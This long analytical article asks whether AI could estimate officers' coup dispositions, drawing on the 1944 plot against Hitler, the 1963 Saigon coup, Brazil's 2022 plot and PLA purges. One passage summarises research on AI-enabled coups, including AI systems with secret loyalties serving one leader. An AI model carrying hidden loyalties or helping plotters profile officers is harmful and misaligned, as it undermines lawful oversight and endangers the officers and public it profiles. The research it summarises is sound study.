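# AI analysis of officer loyalties and security force dispositions before a coup

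## What a coup plotter tries to learn about officers and units

A coup is an illegal attempt by people within the state, usually the military, to seize or keep executive power. Plotters seldom command enough troops to win by force alone, so their success depends on which other commanders join them, which fight back, and which stay in barracks until one side has won. Plotters have always found this hard to learn in advance, because any officer they ask can report them. AI systems that analyse public statements, personnel records or communications might let plotters estimate how officers would act without having to ask them. A government worried about its own army could want the same estimate to prevent a coup. Whether such an estimate could be accurate depends a good deal on what exactly is being estimated.

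Political scientists who count coups use a narrower definition. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open move by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting chief executive. The attempt succeeds if they hold power for at least seven days. It can be bloodless, and civilians can start it. Prime Minister Mamadou Dia of Senegal, for example, attempted a coup in 1962 but failed because he could not win support throughout the military. Powell and Thyne include such cases because soldiers often decide whether attempts begun by civilians succeed.

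In a self-coup, a sitting leader unlawfully seizes powers or extends a term. Powell and Thyne removed 52 of these from their list of candidate events because they leave the incumbent in office. The leader still needs the armed forces to help, or at least not to interfere. In a 2025 interview with Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, said that a head of state usually fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists until no checks remain, and that observers struggle to name the day the coup took place. He gave Venezuela as an example. Officers receive the order from the lawful head of the chain of command, so obeying looks routine and they would have to justify a refusal.

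### Why a few units matter more than the whole army

A pivotal unit is one whose choice could decide the outcome, such as the guard force in the capital. Some coups have needed very few soldiers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites two examples from the political scientist Erica De Bruin. In 1967, 60 troops deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin), and in 1981, 10 soldiers carried out the coup in Ghana. Neither group could have defeated the national army, but the rest of the army did not fight them.

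Time and distance matter because a unit that needs a day to reach the capital may arrive after one side has already seized the ministries and the broadcaster. The attempt by German officers to kill Hitler and overthrow his regime on 20 July 1944 illustrates this. Heinemann's *Das Ende des Staatsstreichs* (2020) recounts that the conspirators in Paris arrested the main SS and security officials as planned and had prepared to shoot them. But the attempt collapsed the same evening in Berlin, where the most important unit they had to mobilise was a guard battalion of five companies.

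But pivotal people do not always command fighting troops. The conspirators ran their coup from the Bendlerblock, the army headquarters in Berlin. Wolfram Röhrig, the lieutenant in charge of signals there, would not have appeared on a list of the Berlin garrison's battalions and guns, but he began to delay the conspirators' messages after the radio reported that Hitler had survived.

### Joining, resisting and staying neutral

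A disposition is whether an officer or unit would join a coup, resist it or stay neutral in given circumstances. A neutral commander may privately favour one side, or may have no view and want confirmation before moving anybody.

Plotters can often succeed without the support of most officers. Davidson described to Filan a hypothetical plotter who controls a tenth of the military, storms the main buildings and frightens the key commanders into silence. Most of the remaining officers may prefer the old government, but they do not know that their colleagues feel the same way. They hear on the radio that the army backs the new leader, and no one contradicts it. Since each officer's best choice depends on what the others seem likely to do, most of them do nothing, and the coup succeeds. Davidson and colleagues list other reasons troops have stayed out of past coups, including fear of bloodshed,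 inertia, and confusion about what was happening until it was too late to act.

However, inaction helps whoever already appears to be governing, so it benefits plotters only after they have taken the centre and can pass for the government. The 20 July plotters never got that far. Their plan needed the commanders of Germany's military districts to act, so neutrality damaged the plot as much as resistance would have. Most of these commanders received the teleprinter message announcing Hitler's death together with the radio report that he was alive, and Heinemann finds that they mostly held back.

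General Friedrich Fromm is harder to label. He commanded the Replacement Army, the home forces through which the conspirators planned to work, and his chief of staff was Claus von Stauffenberg, the officer who planted the bomb. Fromm knew what was going on in his command but committed himself to nothing. On 15 July the conspirators sent out their alert orders too soon, Stauffenberg did not set off the bomb, and they had to pass the alert off as an exercise. Fromm reprimanded General Friedrich Olbricht, one of the leading plotters, but took no further action. On 20 July he learned by telephone that Hitler had survived and refused to take part, so the conspirators locked him in his own office. Officers faithful to the regime later freed him, and around midnight he had Stauffenberg, Olbricht and two others shot. "Neutral" fairly described Fromm all that week, but the plotters could not have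 predicted from that label what he would do by the end of 20 July.

### Loyalty, disposition and conduct

Loyalty is an officer's attachment to a person, faction, institution or constitution. A disposition is best thought of as what the officer would do in each possible situation, such as joining the coup in one and waiting in another. The two often go together, but fear, orders, news and the behaviour of nearby units also shape what an officer would do. Two majors with identical loyalties can end up on opposite sides because only one of them was near a radio and heard the news. Conduct is what an officer or unit does on the day, and it reveals their disposition only for the situation that came about.

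A plotter also needs to know what an officer is loyal to. An officer who carries out a lawful presidential order serves the leader, the army and the constitution at once, so observers can't tell which he would choose if they conflicted. A self-coup forces him to choose between the leader and the constitution. When generals move against a president, he must choose between his chain of command and the president's lawful authority, and his ties to a faction within the army may conflict with both. Davidson told Filan that American military personnel are loyal to the Constitution and strongly expect the same of their colleagues, so a president who wanted their active help in a self-coup would be asking a great deal. If that is right, years of keen service under that president would be poor evidence that an officer would go along.

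The conspirators of 1944 used this ambiguity. They sent their orders through the Replacement Army's ordinary channels and claimed that the army was responding to a coup attempt by part of the Nazi apparatus. An officer could therefore obey with a clear conscience whether he was devoted to Hitler, cared only about the army, or had never thought about politics and did what his general told him.

A commander's loyalties don't settle what the unit will do. Subordinates may refuse a commander's orders, and a staff can act without its commander, as part of Fromm's did while he was under arrest. Many of the soldiers may not know that a coup is under way. The Independent's *Obituary* of Otto Ernst Remer, the major who commanded the Berlin guard battalion, says that many people at the lower levels thought the operation of 20 July was an exercise, and that this is common in military coups. An observer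 can learn almost nothing about the politics of such a unit from what it does in the first hours.

The plotters also misjudged the headquarters staff. Only a handful of people in the Bendlerblock knew of the plot. Stauffenberg and his allies were confident that they knew the staff officers under them, and assumed these men would carry out orders once Hitler was dead. But Hitler survived, and some of the uninformed officers began to fear what they were being drawn into. They organised and overpowered the conspirators, with shooting in the corridors at about 22:30.

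### Major Remer on 20 July 1944

Remer, who commanded the guard battalion, had earned one of Germany's highest decorations at the front and had a reputation as a fanatical National Socialist. Lieutenant General Paul von Hase, the city commandant of Berlin and a member of the conspiracy against Hitler, nevertheless considered him "safe". According to Heinemann, Hase reasoned that Remer would carry out his orders as long as he believed the version of events that came with them.

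Hase was right for about two and a half hours. The alert reached the battalion shortly after 16:00. Remer drove to Hase for instructions and came back with the news that someone had tried to kill the Führer, the army had taken over executive power, and the battalion was to seal off the government quarter. He briefed his company commanders at about 17:00, and the first soldiers soon moved out.

Hans Wilhelm Hagen, a reserve lieutenant who worked at the Propaganda Ministry in civilian life, upset the plan. He was in the barracks only because he had given a political lecture there that afternoon. His account dates from October 1944 and was printed as Hagen (1955), in *Aus den Akten des 20. Juli*. He became suspicious partly because the order did not name anyone as the new authority, and partly because he thought he had seen Walther von Brauchitsch, a field marshal no longer on active service,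 driving through Berlin in full uniform. He took Remer aside, and Remer admitted that he felt uneasy too. The two shook hands on the principle that only the Führer counted for them or, if he was dead, the will he had left. Hagen then went to find Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, while Remer continued to carry out his orders. Hagen says he had suggested that Remer do this so that nobody would suspect them.

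Goebbels received Hagen at 17:25 and, before sending for Remer, asked whether the major was "sicher" (safe), the same word Hase had used. Hagen vouched for Remer with his life. Remer reached Goebbels's residence just before 19:00, still in doubt, and Goebbels put him on the telephone to Hitler, who gave him command of all the armed forces' troops in Berlin and got his promise to put down the coup. The battalion changed sides, but it played a smaller part in ending the coup than legend has it, because its first soldiers reached the Bendlerblock only at about 23:30, after the staff officers inside had already regained control.

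On the morning of 20 July, decent evidence supported each of three possible predictions about Remer.

| Prediction | Against his conduct at 17:00 | Against his conduct after 19:00 |
|---|---|---|
| He will resist, because he is a fanatical National Socialist | Wrong | Right |
| He will obey, because Hase is his superior | Right | Wrong |
| He will obey until he learns that Hitler is alive and wants otherwise | Right | Right |

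The last answer is correct, and it is more or less what Hase believed. He judged Remer well, but his judgement depended on a condition that was not met, because the bomb failed to kill Hitler and the conspirators failed to keep Remer from a working telephone line. Even with a perfect file on Remer, an analyst would have had to forecast the effect of an explosion in East Prussia and the state of communications in Berlin to predict which way the battalion would go.

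The file would also have had gaps. Remer had known Hagen only since the end of April, and Hagen's visit to Goebbels led to the telephone call. By Hagen's account, the unit had begun to turn against the coup before Remer did. On his way to fetch Remer, Hagen told the commander of the first company, at the Brandenburg Gate, that the whole thing was treason, and the officers and sergeants he spoke to there sided with him at once. At the barracks he told another lieutenant to check incoming orders and to change or suppress them as the new situation required. If Remer had decided at 18:30 to stand by Hase, some of his companies might well have refused to follow him.

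Hagen wrote his report while the regime was hanging suspects, so both he and Remer had strong reason to date their doubts as early as possible. A memorandum by Martin Bormann, the head of the Nazi Party's chancellery, appears alongside the report and gives a different account. According to Bormann, a trial had established that Remer was at first inclined to carry out all his orders, and that he went to Goebbels only when Hase gave him permission. Bormann added that nobody questioned Remer's National Socialist convictions. A follow-up note from November 1944 records that no one had ever interrogated Remer about the day. The regime was certain of his loyalty and knew what he had done, but three months later it was still trying to establish what he had been inclined to do at five o'clock that day.

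We also cannot know what Remer would have done if the bomb had killed Hitler. Hase expected him to obey. The handshake with Hagen, if it happened as described, suggests that Remer might have looked for an heir to follow, and Goebbels would have been quick to offer himself as the heir's spokesman. Predictions about what an officer would have done in circumstances that never occurred cannot be scored as right or wrong.

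### The secrecy dilemma

Hase had to rely on his impression of Remer because asking him directly was too dangerous. Coup plotters always face this dilemma, because any officer they sound out may report them, but they cannot be sure of an officer's loyalties without approaching him.

Suppose, for illustration, that every officer approached has a 5% chance of reporting the approach, and that each decides independently. The plot then has about a 60% chance of staying secret after ten conversations, 36% after twenty, and 13% after forty. Real plotters start with their friends, which makes the first conversations safer than this and the later ones more dangerous. The later ones often matter most. A sensible government puts people it trusts in charge of the guard force, so the officers whose answers would be most valuable are also among the most likely to go straight to the authorities. An officer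 may also say yes just to end the conversation safely. Some, like Fromm, neither join nor report, which leaves the plotters with a man who knows about them and has promised nothing.

The conspirators of 1944 settled for a very small circle, personal judgement about everyone outside it, and a cover story. This kept the plot secret until the bomb went off. A few hours later the cover story was exposed, and the officers who had obeyed orders because of it had no commitment to the plot.

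Nobody knows how often sounding people out has wrecked a plot. Powell and Thyne leave plots and rumours out of their coup data, partly because large news organisations often miss them and partly because governments have reasons to invent or exaggerate them. The data will therefore usually omit a conspiracy that failed because the wrong officer heard about it. Powell and Thyne discarded 167 candidate events in which no one had openly challenged the executive, most of them plots and rumours. One was an alleged plot in Haiti in October 2000, which ended with the arrest of eight senior police officers. They have since kept the data up to date under the same definition.

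AI attracts attention in this setting because it seems to offer a way around the dilemma. If software could infer an officer's disposition from what he has already written, done or said to others, the plotters would not have to approach him, and he would have nothing to report. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, holds that frontier AI is already changing how case officers, who collect intelligence from human sources, do their job. It also notes that some people think AI and other new technology threaten human intelligence as a whole. These claims are about espionage in general, and it would take a further argument to show that AI can infer a battalion commander's loyalties. Secrecy would also remain a problem, because the people who obtain the data and run the analysis could talk.

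Published work on AI-enabled coups offers little help with that argument. Davidson and colleagues' long report on how a small group could use AI to seize power is organised around AI workforces loyal to a single leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful AI. Its main text does not discuss mapping the loyalties of human officers. It comes closest in a passage on a head of state who asks AI advisers whether the military's AI systems are loyal enough to support a coup, and in a remark that AI could help a leader form valuable alliances. The report omits the subject because it is mainly concerned with a future where machines have replaced the soldiers whose cooperation a coup now requires.

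## How plotters and their backers have mapped the armed forces

Coup plotters try not to write down which officers they count as friends, enemies or undecided, so few such lists survive. The American backers of the 1963 coup in Saigon wrote the fullest one.

Ngo Dinh Diem had led South Vietnam since 1954. His brother Ngo Dinh Nhu directed the ruling party, some of the intelligence services and the army's Special Forces. On 21 August 1963 Nhu raided the main Buddhist pagodas in a way that made the army look responsible. Within days, South Vietnamese officers were asking Americans how Washington would respond to a coup. *JFK Tape Details High-Level Vietnam Coup Plotting in 1963* (Prados, 2003) traces President Kennedy's part in what followed. On 29 August Kennedy adopted instructions under which the United States would not join in planning a coup but would support one with a good chance of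 succeeding. To judge that chance, his administration had to estimate who would fight for Diem.

### Colby's count of the forces in Saigon

Kennedy held his last meeting about the coup on the afternoon of 29 October, three days before it happened. William Colby, who ran the CIA's Far East division, opened with an assessment of the forces. According to the State Department's minutes, the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1963), he put the forces for and against the government in Saigon at about 9,800 each and classed another 18,000 or so in the area as neutral. He listed the Presidential Guard (apart from one element), the Special Forces and the armoured unit in Saigon as loyal to Diem, and the airborne troops, the air force and some of the Marines as against him. CIA director John McCone's notes, the National Security Archive's *Notes on Meeting* (1963), also give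 18,000 neutrals, but McCone wrote that the two sides had about an equal number of key units and gave no number of men for either.

Colby explained that the count came from the CIA station's overall assessment, not from the latest message from General Tran Van Don, the plotters' main contact with the Americans. Kennedy would have learned mostly what the plotters hoped if the count had come from Don alone.

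Nearly half of the roughly 37,600 troops in this estimate were neutral. If one in ten of these neutral troops had joined the coup, the plotters would have outnumbered Diem's forces by about 11,600 to 9,800. If all of them had joined, the margin would have been 27,800 to 9,800. Diem would have had the same advantage if they had sided with him instead. Colby's figures were therefore compatible with almost any outcome, including a rout of either side.

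Kennedy nevertheless took the even split as a reason to hold back. On the tape of the meeting, excerpted in the Miller Center's *The Road to Disaster* (2023), he says that a coup makes no sense if the forces around Saigon are almost even. He wanted to identify the units that were in doubt or loyal to Diem, and wanted the plotters to show they had support in those units. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, replied that surprise might make up for the lack of a numerical advantage. The president's brother Robert, the attorney general, thought the whole basis was flimsy because one American official had been in contact with one general, who said he had lined up some others.

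The president gave a good reason not to take the count too literally when he recalled, according to the State Department's minutes, that the South Korean coup had begun with relatively few troops and had drawn in most of the forces as it went on. Threshold models, in which each person joins once enough others have, describe this kind of growth. If the same happened in Saigon, a unit's neutrality on 29 October would be weak evidence of where it would stand by the evening of the coup.

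### Three estimates on the same day

Kennedy's officials disagreed on the balance of forces. The State Department's *Briefing Paper* for the meeting warned of many gaps in the information, which Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador in Saigon, attributed to security. The *Briefing Paper* still concluded, from the units reported to be in the plot, that the coup group had "at least a preponderance of the forces", and possibly a great preponderance, since a unit missing from the list was not necessarily against the coup. An unsigned memorandum of the same date, attached to McCone's notes, described the pro-government group as probably the largest and the pro-coup group as smaller.

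So on the same day, different officials in one government judged that the plotters were ahead, level and behind. They disagreed partly because they treated units they knew nothing about in different ways. The State Department started from the units that had reportedly joined and left the rest open, while Colby put undecided units in a separate category. The memorandum gives no figures, so we can't tell how its author reached the opposite view.

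The trend was just as unclear. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume IV, Vietnam, January-August 1963* includes a late August estimate by General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Taylor said that troops loyal to Diem outnumbered the likely rebels two to one in the Saigon area, but that the generals who might rebel had more troops than Diem outside it. Two months later, Colby estimated that the two sides in the capital were equal. Yet when Kennedy asked what had changed since August, Colby said only that two Marine units had moved to the palace side, which should have left the plotters worse off. According to the unsigned memorandum, the pro-coup force had grown since August.

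These statements can't all be right if everyone counted the same way. The CIA may have moved some units from "loyal" to "neutral" in the meantime, or the minutes may be imprecise. Either way, Kennedy could not have learned from the statements whether the plotters were gaining.

Bundy's agenda, printed as the State Department's *Briefing Paper Prepared in the White House* (1963), called for estimates of the prospective balance of forces and of the number and quality of the military leaders committed to the coup. It also raised whether Washington could insist on an independent check, and whether to ask General Paul Harkins, who led the American military advisers, for a separate evaluation. Those at the meeting agreed to cable Saigon for a detailed assessment. Little time remained to produce one, and Don had said that the Americans might see the plans only four hours before the coup.

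### Where the information came from

In late August the CIA wrote a paper called "Cast of Characters in South Vietnam". According to the National Security Archive (2013), it did so because earlier White House conversations had raised the worry that nobody in Washington knew who was who in Saigon.

After that, the Americans learned about the plot mostly from conversations with people who were in it. Nichter and Prados (2020) describe the meetings between the generals and Lucien Conein, a CIA officer. On 23 October Don demanded assurances about the American position, and Conein challenged him to prove that the coup group was genuine. Proof would have meant giving names and plans, and the generals had just seen what could happen when Americans learned of a plot. Harkins had discouraged a more junior officer who was talking about a different coup, and word of it had reached Diem. The backers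 faced a version of the plotters' own secrecy dilemma, because the details they needed to judge the plot could have destroyed it if they leaked.

Some of the reporting rested on much less evidence. A CIA field report from September, reproduced as The Black Vault's *Involvement of the Commanding Officer of the Eighth Regiment, Fifth Infantry Division* (1963), relays Major Nguyen Van Tu's claim to an American observer that a coup would begin with a revolt by half of the Presidential Guard and part of the airborne forces. The CIA called the claim unusual, because the Guard had a reputation for extreme loyalty to Diem, and added that nobody could assess whether Tu's group would act. Five weeks later Colby still listed the Guard as loyal, "except for one element". Reports like Tu's may explain that exception, but the minutes give no reason for it.

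The generals had also been assessing the forces loyal to Diem. Speaking from memory twelve years later, Conein testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee (1975) that they had abandoned an earlier coup partly because they lacked the forces to fight the units loyal to him. He named elements of the Marines and the Rangers, the Presidential Guard and above all the Special Forces, which he called the best armed troops available.

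Nhu was trying to find out the same things from the other side. In July, fifteen weeks before the generals moved against Diem, he told the CIA's station chief that he met with them weekly and had brought up the subject of a coup himself. He called this a "psychoanalytic" technique that might get them to reveal their intentions. But any officer who hears the president's brother talk about coups has a motive to sound loyal, whatever he thinks. Feigning loyalty in this way is preference falsification, which means expressing views one does not hold because it would be risky to show the real ones.

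Senior Americans misread the generals as well. Frederick Nolting, Lodge's predecessor as ambassador, told Kennedy in August that he did not believe they would carry out a coup. Taylor, an experienced soldier, visited Saigon around the end of September and wrote afterwards that the generals had "little stomach" for government and had been neutralised. At almost the same time, Don was telling Conein that the generals now had a specific plan. The coup followed about a month later.

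### What the units did on 1 November

The generals gave the American embassy four minutes' warning and then cut the American military advisers' telephone lines. A CIA memorandum written during the coup is the best document to compare with Colby's list.

| Unit | CIA assessment, 29 October | Reported conduct during the coup |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential Guard | Pro-government, except for one element | Largely neutralised or suppressed, except close to the palace |
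| Special Forces | Pro-government | Largely neutralised or suppressed, except close to the palace |
| Armoured unit in Saigon | Pro-government | Not mentioned |
| Airborne troops | Against the palace | Three battalions moved into the city to join the coup |
| Air force | Against the palace | Elements took part in the coup |
| Marines | Some parts against the palace; two units had moved over to it | Two battalions moved into the city to join the coup |
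| About 18,000 other troops in the area | Neutral | The generals reported that all major combat units next to the capital supported them |

Colby sorted the named units fairly accurately. The memorandum does not place the Guard or the Special Forces among the attackers, and the airborne troops and the air force joined the side he expected. His most likely mistake was the Marines, because two of their battalions joined the coup three days after he had reported two Marine units moving towards Diem. But neither document identifies the Marine units, so they may have been different ones.

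The expectation of an even and possibly long fight was wrong. Rusk, the secretary of state, had worried about prolonged fighting, and Bundy had spoken of a three-day war in the city. Kennedy had asked about the failed coup of 1960, when delay had helped Diem, as Colby had pointed out in August. This time, according to Nichter and Prados, the coup forces fairly quickly corralled Diem and his men in the Gia Long Palace. Diem handwrote a proclamation ordering the army to obey only him and asking loyal forces outside Saigon for help. He lost power within hours, and the military killed him and Nhu the next day.

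One reason was that the balance of forces in Saigon, which worried Kennedy on 29 October, left out troops who could reach the city. The battalions that entered Saigon came from Bien Hoa, Vung Tau and Binh Duong Province. Parts of the 5th Division, headquartered at Bien Hoa, also took part, and the 7th Division to the south reportedly supported the coup. The administration had information about the forces outside the capital. Taylor had said in August that the generals were stronger there.

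Another reason is that loyal units were not necessarily useful to Diem. In the CIA's memorandum, "neutralised" could mean that a guard force had lost a fight, that its commander was under arrest or that it had decided not to act. The Guard and the Special Forces may have been as loyal as Colby believed, but even then their loyalty was a poor guide to what they could do for Diem.

The Americans had also been changing the balance of forces they were trying to measure. In the autumn they cut off military aid to the Special Forces, the unit most directly under the control of Diem and Nhu. According to the National Security Archive, this both put pressure on Diem and weakened the troops he might need against a coup. On the morning of the coup, the CIA gave the plotters $42,000. Because the United States, Diem's main ally, was helping to bring about the result, the outcome is a poor test of American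 predictions.

The right-hand column of the table is also hard to treat as ground truth (the known correct answers for checking a prediction), because the CIA took the troop movements from the generals, who had good reason to say that the whole army was with them. Commanders who could see who was winning had reason to say they had been on that side from the start. Support was incomplete. The navy apparently did not sympathise with the coup, although it seems to have been neutralised, and according to one report its commander was dead. The position of I Corps, in the far north, was uncertain.

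Of the three estimates from 29 October, the State Department's came closest to what happened. It also relied most openly on reports of who had joined the plot, and its drafters admitted gaps they could not fill. Kennedy's advisers had good reason to want an independent check, because plotters seeking foreign support have a strong incentive to exaggerate. These plotters' strength was real, but nobody in the Cabinet Room had a reliable way of knowing that.

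### Brazil, November and December 2022

Some of the conspirators in Brazil recorded their views of the army, mostly on their phones. After Jair Bolsonaro lost the presidential election of October 2022, according to prosecutors, a group of officers worked to keep him in office through a decree that he would sign and the armed forces would enforce. This would have been a self-coup, and it depended on the existing commanders.

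The main source here is *Sustentação oral*, the closing argument of Brazil's federal prosecution service (MPF) against nine army officers and a federal police officer. In two earlier trials, the same Supreme Court panel had found that an attempted coup took place. In November 2025, the panel convicted nine of these ten defendants and acquitted the tenth, a general, for lack of evidence. The defendants disputed important parts of the prosecution's account.

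On 26 November 2022 a colonel proposed gathering some Special Forces officers in key posts to discuss how they could influence their chiefs. Another colonel, who worked at the army's intelligence centre and wrote assessments of the national situation for the army commander's office, agreed at once. The two drew up a guest list of only Special Forces men, many of them assistants to senior commanders. They met two days later in the function room of a third colonel's apartment building. The third colonel served under a general well known for rejecting any coup, so his superior's politics were not a reliable guide to his own.

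During the evening the officers took notes in WhatsApp, and police later recovered them. The officers had listed a "lack of cohesion within the force" as an obstacle. The defendants said the evening was an informal gathering of friends with no agenda, and that colonels had no means of influencing a four-star general. The prosecutors answered that the officers resorted to unusual pressure because ordinary persuasion had failed.

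The pressure came through an open letter to the army's commander from serving senior officers. One major sent the text and the link for signing it to 76 contacts. The organisers expected the letter to leak, and a broadcaster with a large military following announced that he would name the generals who were holding out. He told his audience that he had never seen such a consensus of discontent. A letter like this is weak evidence about the officers who sign it. Some may sign because their friends have, or to avoid a reputation for cowardice, and an officer who signs a petition may not be willing to move troops. According to the prosecutors, the group wanted to create an appearance of cohesion, in which dissenters would look like deserters.

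The strongest claim about the army's mood came after the plan had failed, from the police officer among the defendants, who had served on the security team of the president-elect, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. On 2 January 2023, the day after Lula took office, the officer told a contact in an audio message that "100%" of the troops had wanted to act and that only the generals would not let them. He also said that Lula's party had bought the generals.

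There is little reason to believe the figure. The speaker was a policeman, he cited no count, and he was explaining the failure of a coup he had hoped to join. Conspirators hear mostly from people willing to discuss the plot with them. An officer who disapproved would have had good reason to keep quiet or change the subject, and his silence would have been easy to mistake for consent. One of the colonels similarly predicted in a chat group on 21 December that if Bolsonaro invoked Article 142 of the constitution, which sets out the role of the armed forces, no general would be able to hold back the troops. Bolsonaro gave no such order, so the prediction was never tested.

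The part about the generals was largely true. Prosecutors say the draft decree was formally presented to the service commanders, and the army's commander, General Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, expressly refused it on 7 December. They say the plan failed only because the army and air force commands resisted, and they count the navy's commander as a supporter.

Below that level, the conspirators were much less sure. Mauro Cid, Bolsonaro's aide-de-camp, who later cooperated with the investigation, testified that each officer, in his own niche, had different information about what particular generals thought. According to Cid, everybody said that one general, the man the court later acquitted, would be the one to act if the president ordered it.

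The evidence about the general shows how such an entry could come about. On 9 December he met Bolsonaro at the presidential residence from 18:25 to 19:18. At 18:57 one of the colonels messaged Cid to ask whether the conversation was going well. Cid replied that it was not over yet, but that the general wanted to go ahead as long as the president signed. In court, Cid said the general had told him this on his way out. But Cid sent his reply about twenty minutes before the meeting ended, so he cannot have based it on that exchange. He may have had another source, or he may have been passing on what he expected to hear. The colonel could not tell which. He had only an aide's report of a conditional promise, and the president never signed.

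The conspirators also tried to infer commanders' intentions from their movements. On 21 December the colonel from the intelligence centre wrote that the wind was changing in the garrison. He cited Freire Gomes's decision to cancel a farewell event in Goiânia and meet all the four-star generals in the garrison instead. The colonel assessed the national situation for Freire Gomes's office, so he was about as close to the decision as anyone outside the high command could be. Freire Gomes did not change his position, and Lula took office eleven days later.

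The group correctly identified the main obstacle and the commanders responsible for it, but that knowledge did not give them a way to overcome it. Their beliefs about everyone else came from rumour, hope and their friends' views. Most of those beliefs can't be judged right or wrong, because no order went out to the troops.

### Why these plots left records

Each of these three plots either had a foreign backer that kept records or was investigated by the authorities. The Saigon estimates survive because Kennedy taped his meetings and the American government kept and later released its papers. The Brazilian messages are available because police seized the phones. Much of what is known about Major Remer's wavering in Berlin in 1944 comes from the Nazi regime, which was hunting for the guilty at the time.

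The surviving evidence suffers from selection bias, because officers who judged their colleagues well, talked only face to face and took power quickly would have had little reason to write anything down and good reason to tidy up the story afterwards. Datasets of coup attempts, such as Powell and Thyne's, don't record what the plotters believed about each battalion. Nobody can therefore calculate how often plotters have judged an army correctly, or whether those who did so succeeded more often.

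The surviving cases could make plotters look either worse or better at mapping the armed forces than they are. Exposed plots may be the clumsier ones. That is plausible for Brazil, where one of the colonels reassured his chat group that anyone who read their messages would prefer to pretend he hadn't. But exposure can also come from bad luck or a good police force, and plots with a foreign backer may be unusually well informed and well funded.

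Even the Saigon record mainly shows what the Americans believed. The generals withheld their plans for security reasons, so the American papers do not contain their own list of who would join, if they ever made one. Decisions to abandon a plot usually go unrecorded. Conein said the generals dropped one plan for lack of troops. They had judged the forces against them too strong and stopped before anyone fired a shot, and that decision would probably have left no trace if they had not been talking to the CIA.

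## What records and messages reveal about an officer's allegiance

Plotters and their foreign backers have mostly relied on what officers told them. An analyst who cannot approach the officers has to work from public sources, personnel files and private communications, none of which directly records allegiance.

| Data | What it records | What an analyst has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Open sources | Postings, promotions, public appearances, published statements | Who an officer's patrons and friends are, and whether he would side with them |
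| Personnel files | Rank, branch, length of service, career setbacks | Whether he is content or aggrieved, and whether that would affect his conduct |
| Communications | Who wrote to whom, when, and in what words | Whether he meant it, and whether he would act on it |

### Shared postings in the Chinese army

China's People's Liberation Army, which belongs to the Communist Party, publishes little about its officers' politics, so scholars look for factional ties in their official biographies. *How the Party Commands the Gun* (Mattingly 2022) uses the career records of 1,231 senior officers. It counts an officer as tied to a top leader if he served in a military region or district while that leader held a senior party or defence-mobilisation post there. For instance, Xi Jinping governed Fujian from 1999 to 2002 and regularly met the commanders of the Nanjing Military Region, where Wang Jiaocheng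 was deputy chief of staff. Mattingly reasons that the two would have come into contact. Xi later gave Wang command of another region.

The biographies show only that two men worked in the same area at the same time. An analyst still has to assume that they met, did each other favours and came to trust each other as a result. Mattingly tested whether officers with these ties rose further. Among 674 officers who served between 1978 and 2019, about 41% of those with a tie reached the Central Committee, a party body of around 200 members, against 21% of those without one. The gap shrank from 19 percentage points to 15 once he allowed for training, combat experience, age and other differences. *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"* (Jetter and Swasito, 2024) reproduced the main results of the published version from Mattingly's own data.

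A gap of that size matters to a historian of the PLA, but it is weak evidence about any one general, because the tie alone accounted for about 2.5% of the variation in who reached the Central Committee. Promotion is also evidence of whom the leader trusted, and he could be wrong. Mattingly argues that leaders promote people they have worked with because loyalty is hard to observe in advance. An outsider who infers loyalty from shared postings is therefore largely repeating the leader's own guess.

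### Did analysts foresee the purges of 2025 and 2026?

Xi's choices of top officers turned out badly, at least in his own opinion. In *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) counted 36 generals and lieutenant generals whom the authorities had officially purged since 2022, and another 65 who were missing or potentially purged. Of the 35 officers Xi had promoted to the top rank since 2020, 32 appear to have come under investigation. Of the other three, one had died and two had been promoted only in December 2025. Because almost all of these officers appear to have been investigated, their ties to Xi could not have helped an analyst predict which ones would be.

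The investigation of Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior general, surprised people most. His father had fought alongside Xi's, and Xi had kept him on in 2022, when he was 72 and observers expected him to retire. According to CNA's *‘No absolute relationships’*, many people considered him politically secure, even untouchable. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced that he and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, were under investigation. The Independent's *Two of China’s most senior generals have been dismissed* (2026) noted fewer warning signs than in other recent cases. Jonathan Czin, a former leading China analyst at the CIA, called the investigation "astonishing" in Newsmax's *'Nobody Is Safe'* (2026). Mattingly, who knows the appointments data well, said in an article carried by the Deccan Herald that people would not have expected this of Xi even five years earlier.

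Analysts did better at noticing a purge that had already begun. Rumours about Zhang circulated for about a week before the announcement, and the reports pointed to his absence from a study session on 20 January. Lin and colleagues also relied on absences from important meetings to identify their 65 uncertain cases. But this method can mislead. Wang Qiang, who commanded the Central Theatre, disappeared from view and probably came under investigation, but he reappeared before losing the post. The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reported that the Politburo expelled Zhang and Liu from the party and the military in September 2026. The investigation had been public for eight months by then.

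Phillip Saunders and Joel Wuthnow, who study the PLA at the US National Defense University, had described the broad problem in May 2025 in a newspaper article entitled "Xi Can't Trust His Own Military". But a warning about the whole army is much easier to get right than a forecast about a named general.

Analysts still disagree about what the purges were for. Wuthnow (2026), in *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, checked the careers of 43 purged officers against the popular theory that Xi was breaking up a faction around He Weidong, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, the party's top military body. Eighteen of them had served in the same command or theatre as He Weidong at the same time, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the surviving generals had the same connection. Wuthnow found only limited support for the theory. Most of the 43 had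 no career link to He Weidong or his supposed ally Miao Hua, and the political commissar who had served beside He Weidong in the Eastern Theatre kept his place. Wuthnow concluded that Xi mainly wanted to clean up corruption and get the army ready to fight. Lin and colleagues think that corruption charges leave much unexplained and that politics played a key role, and the public biographies are compatible with both views.

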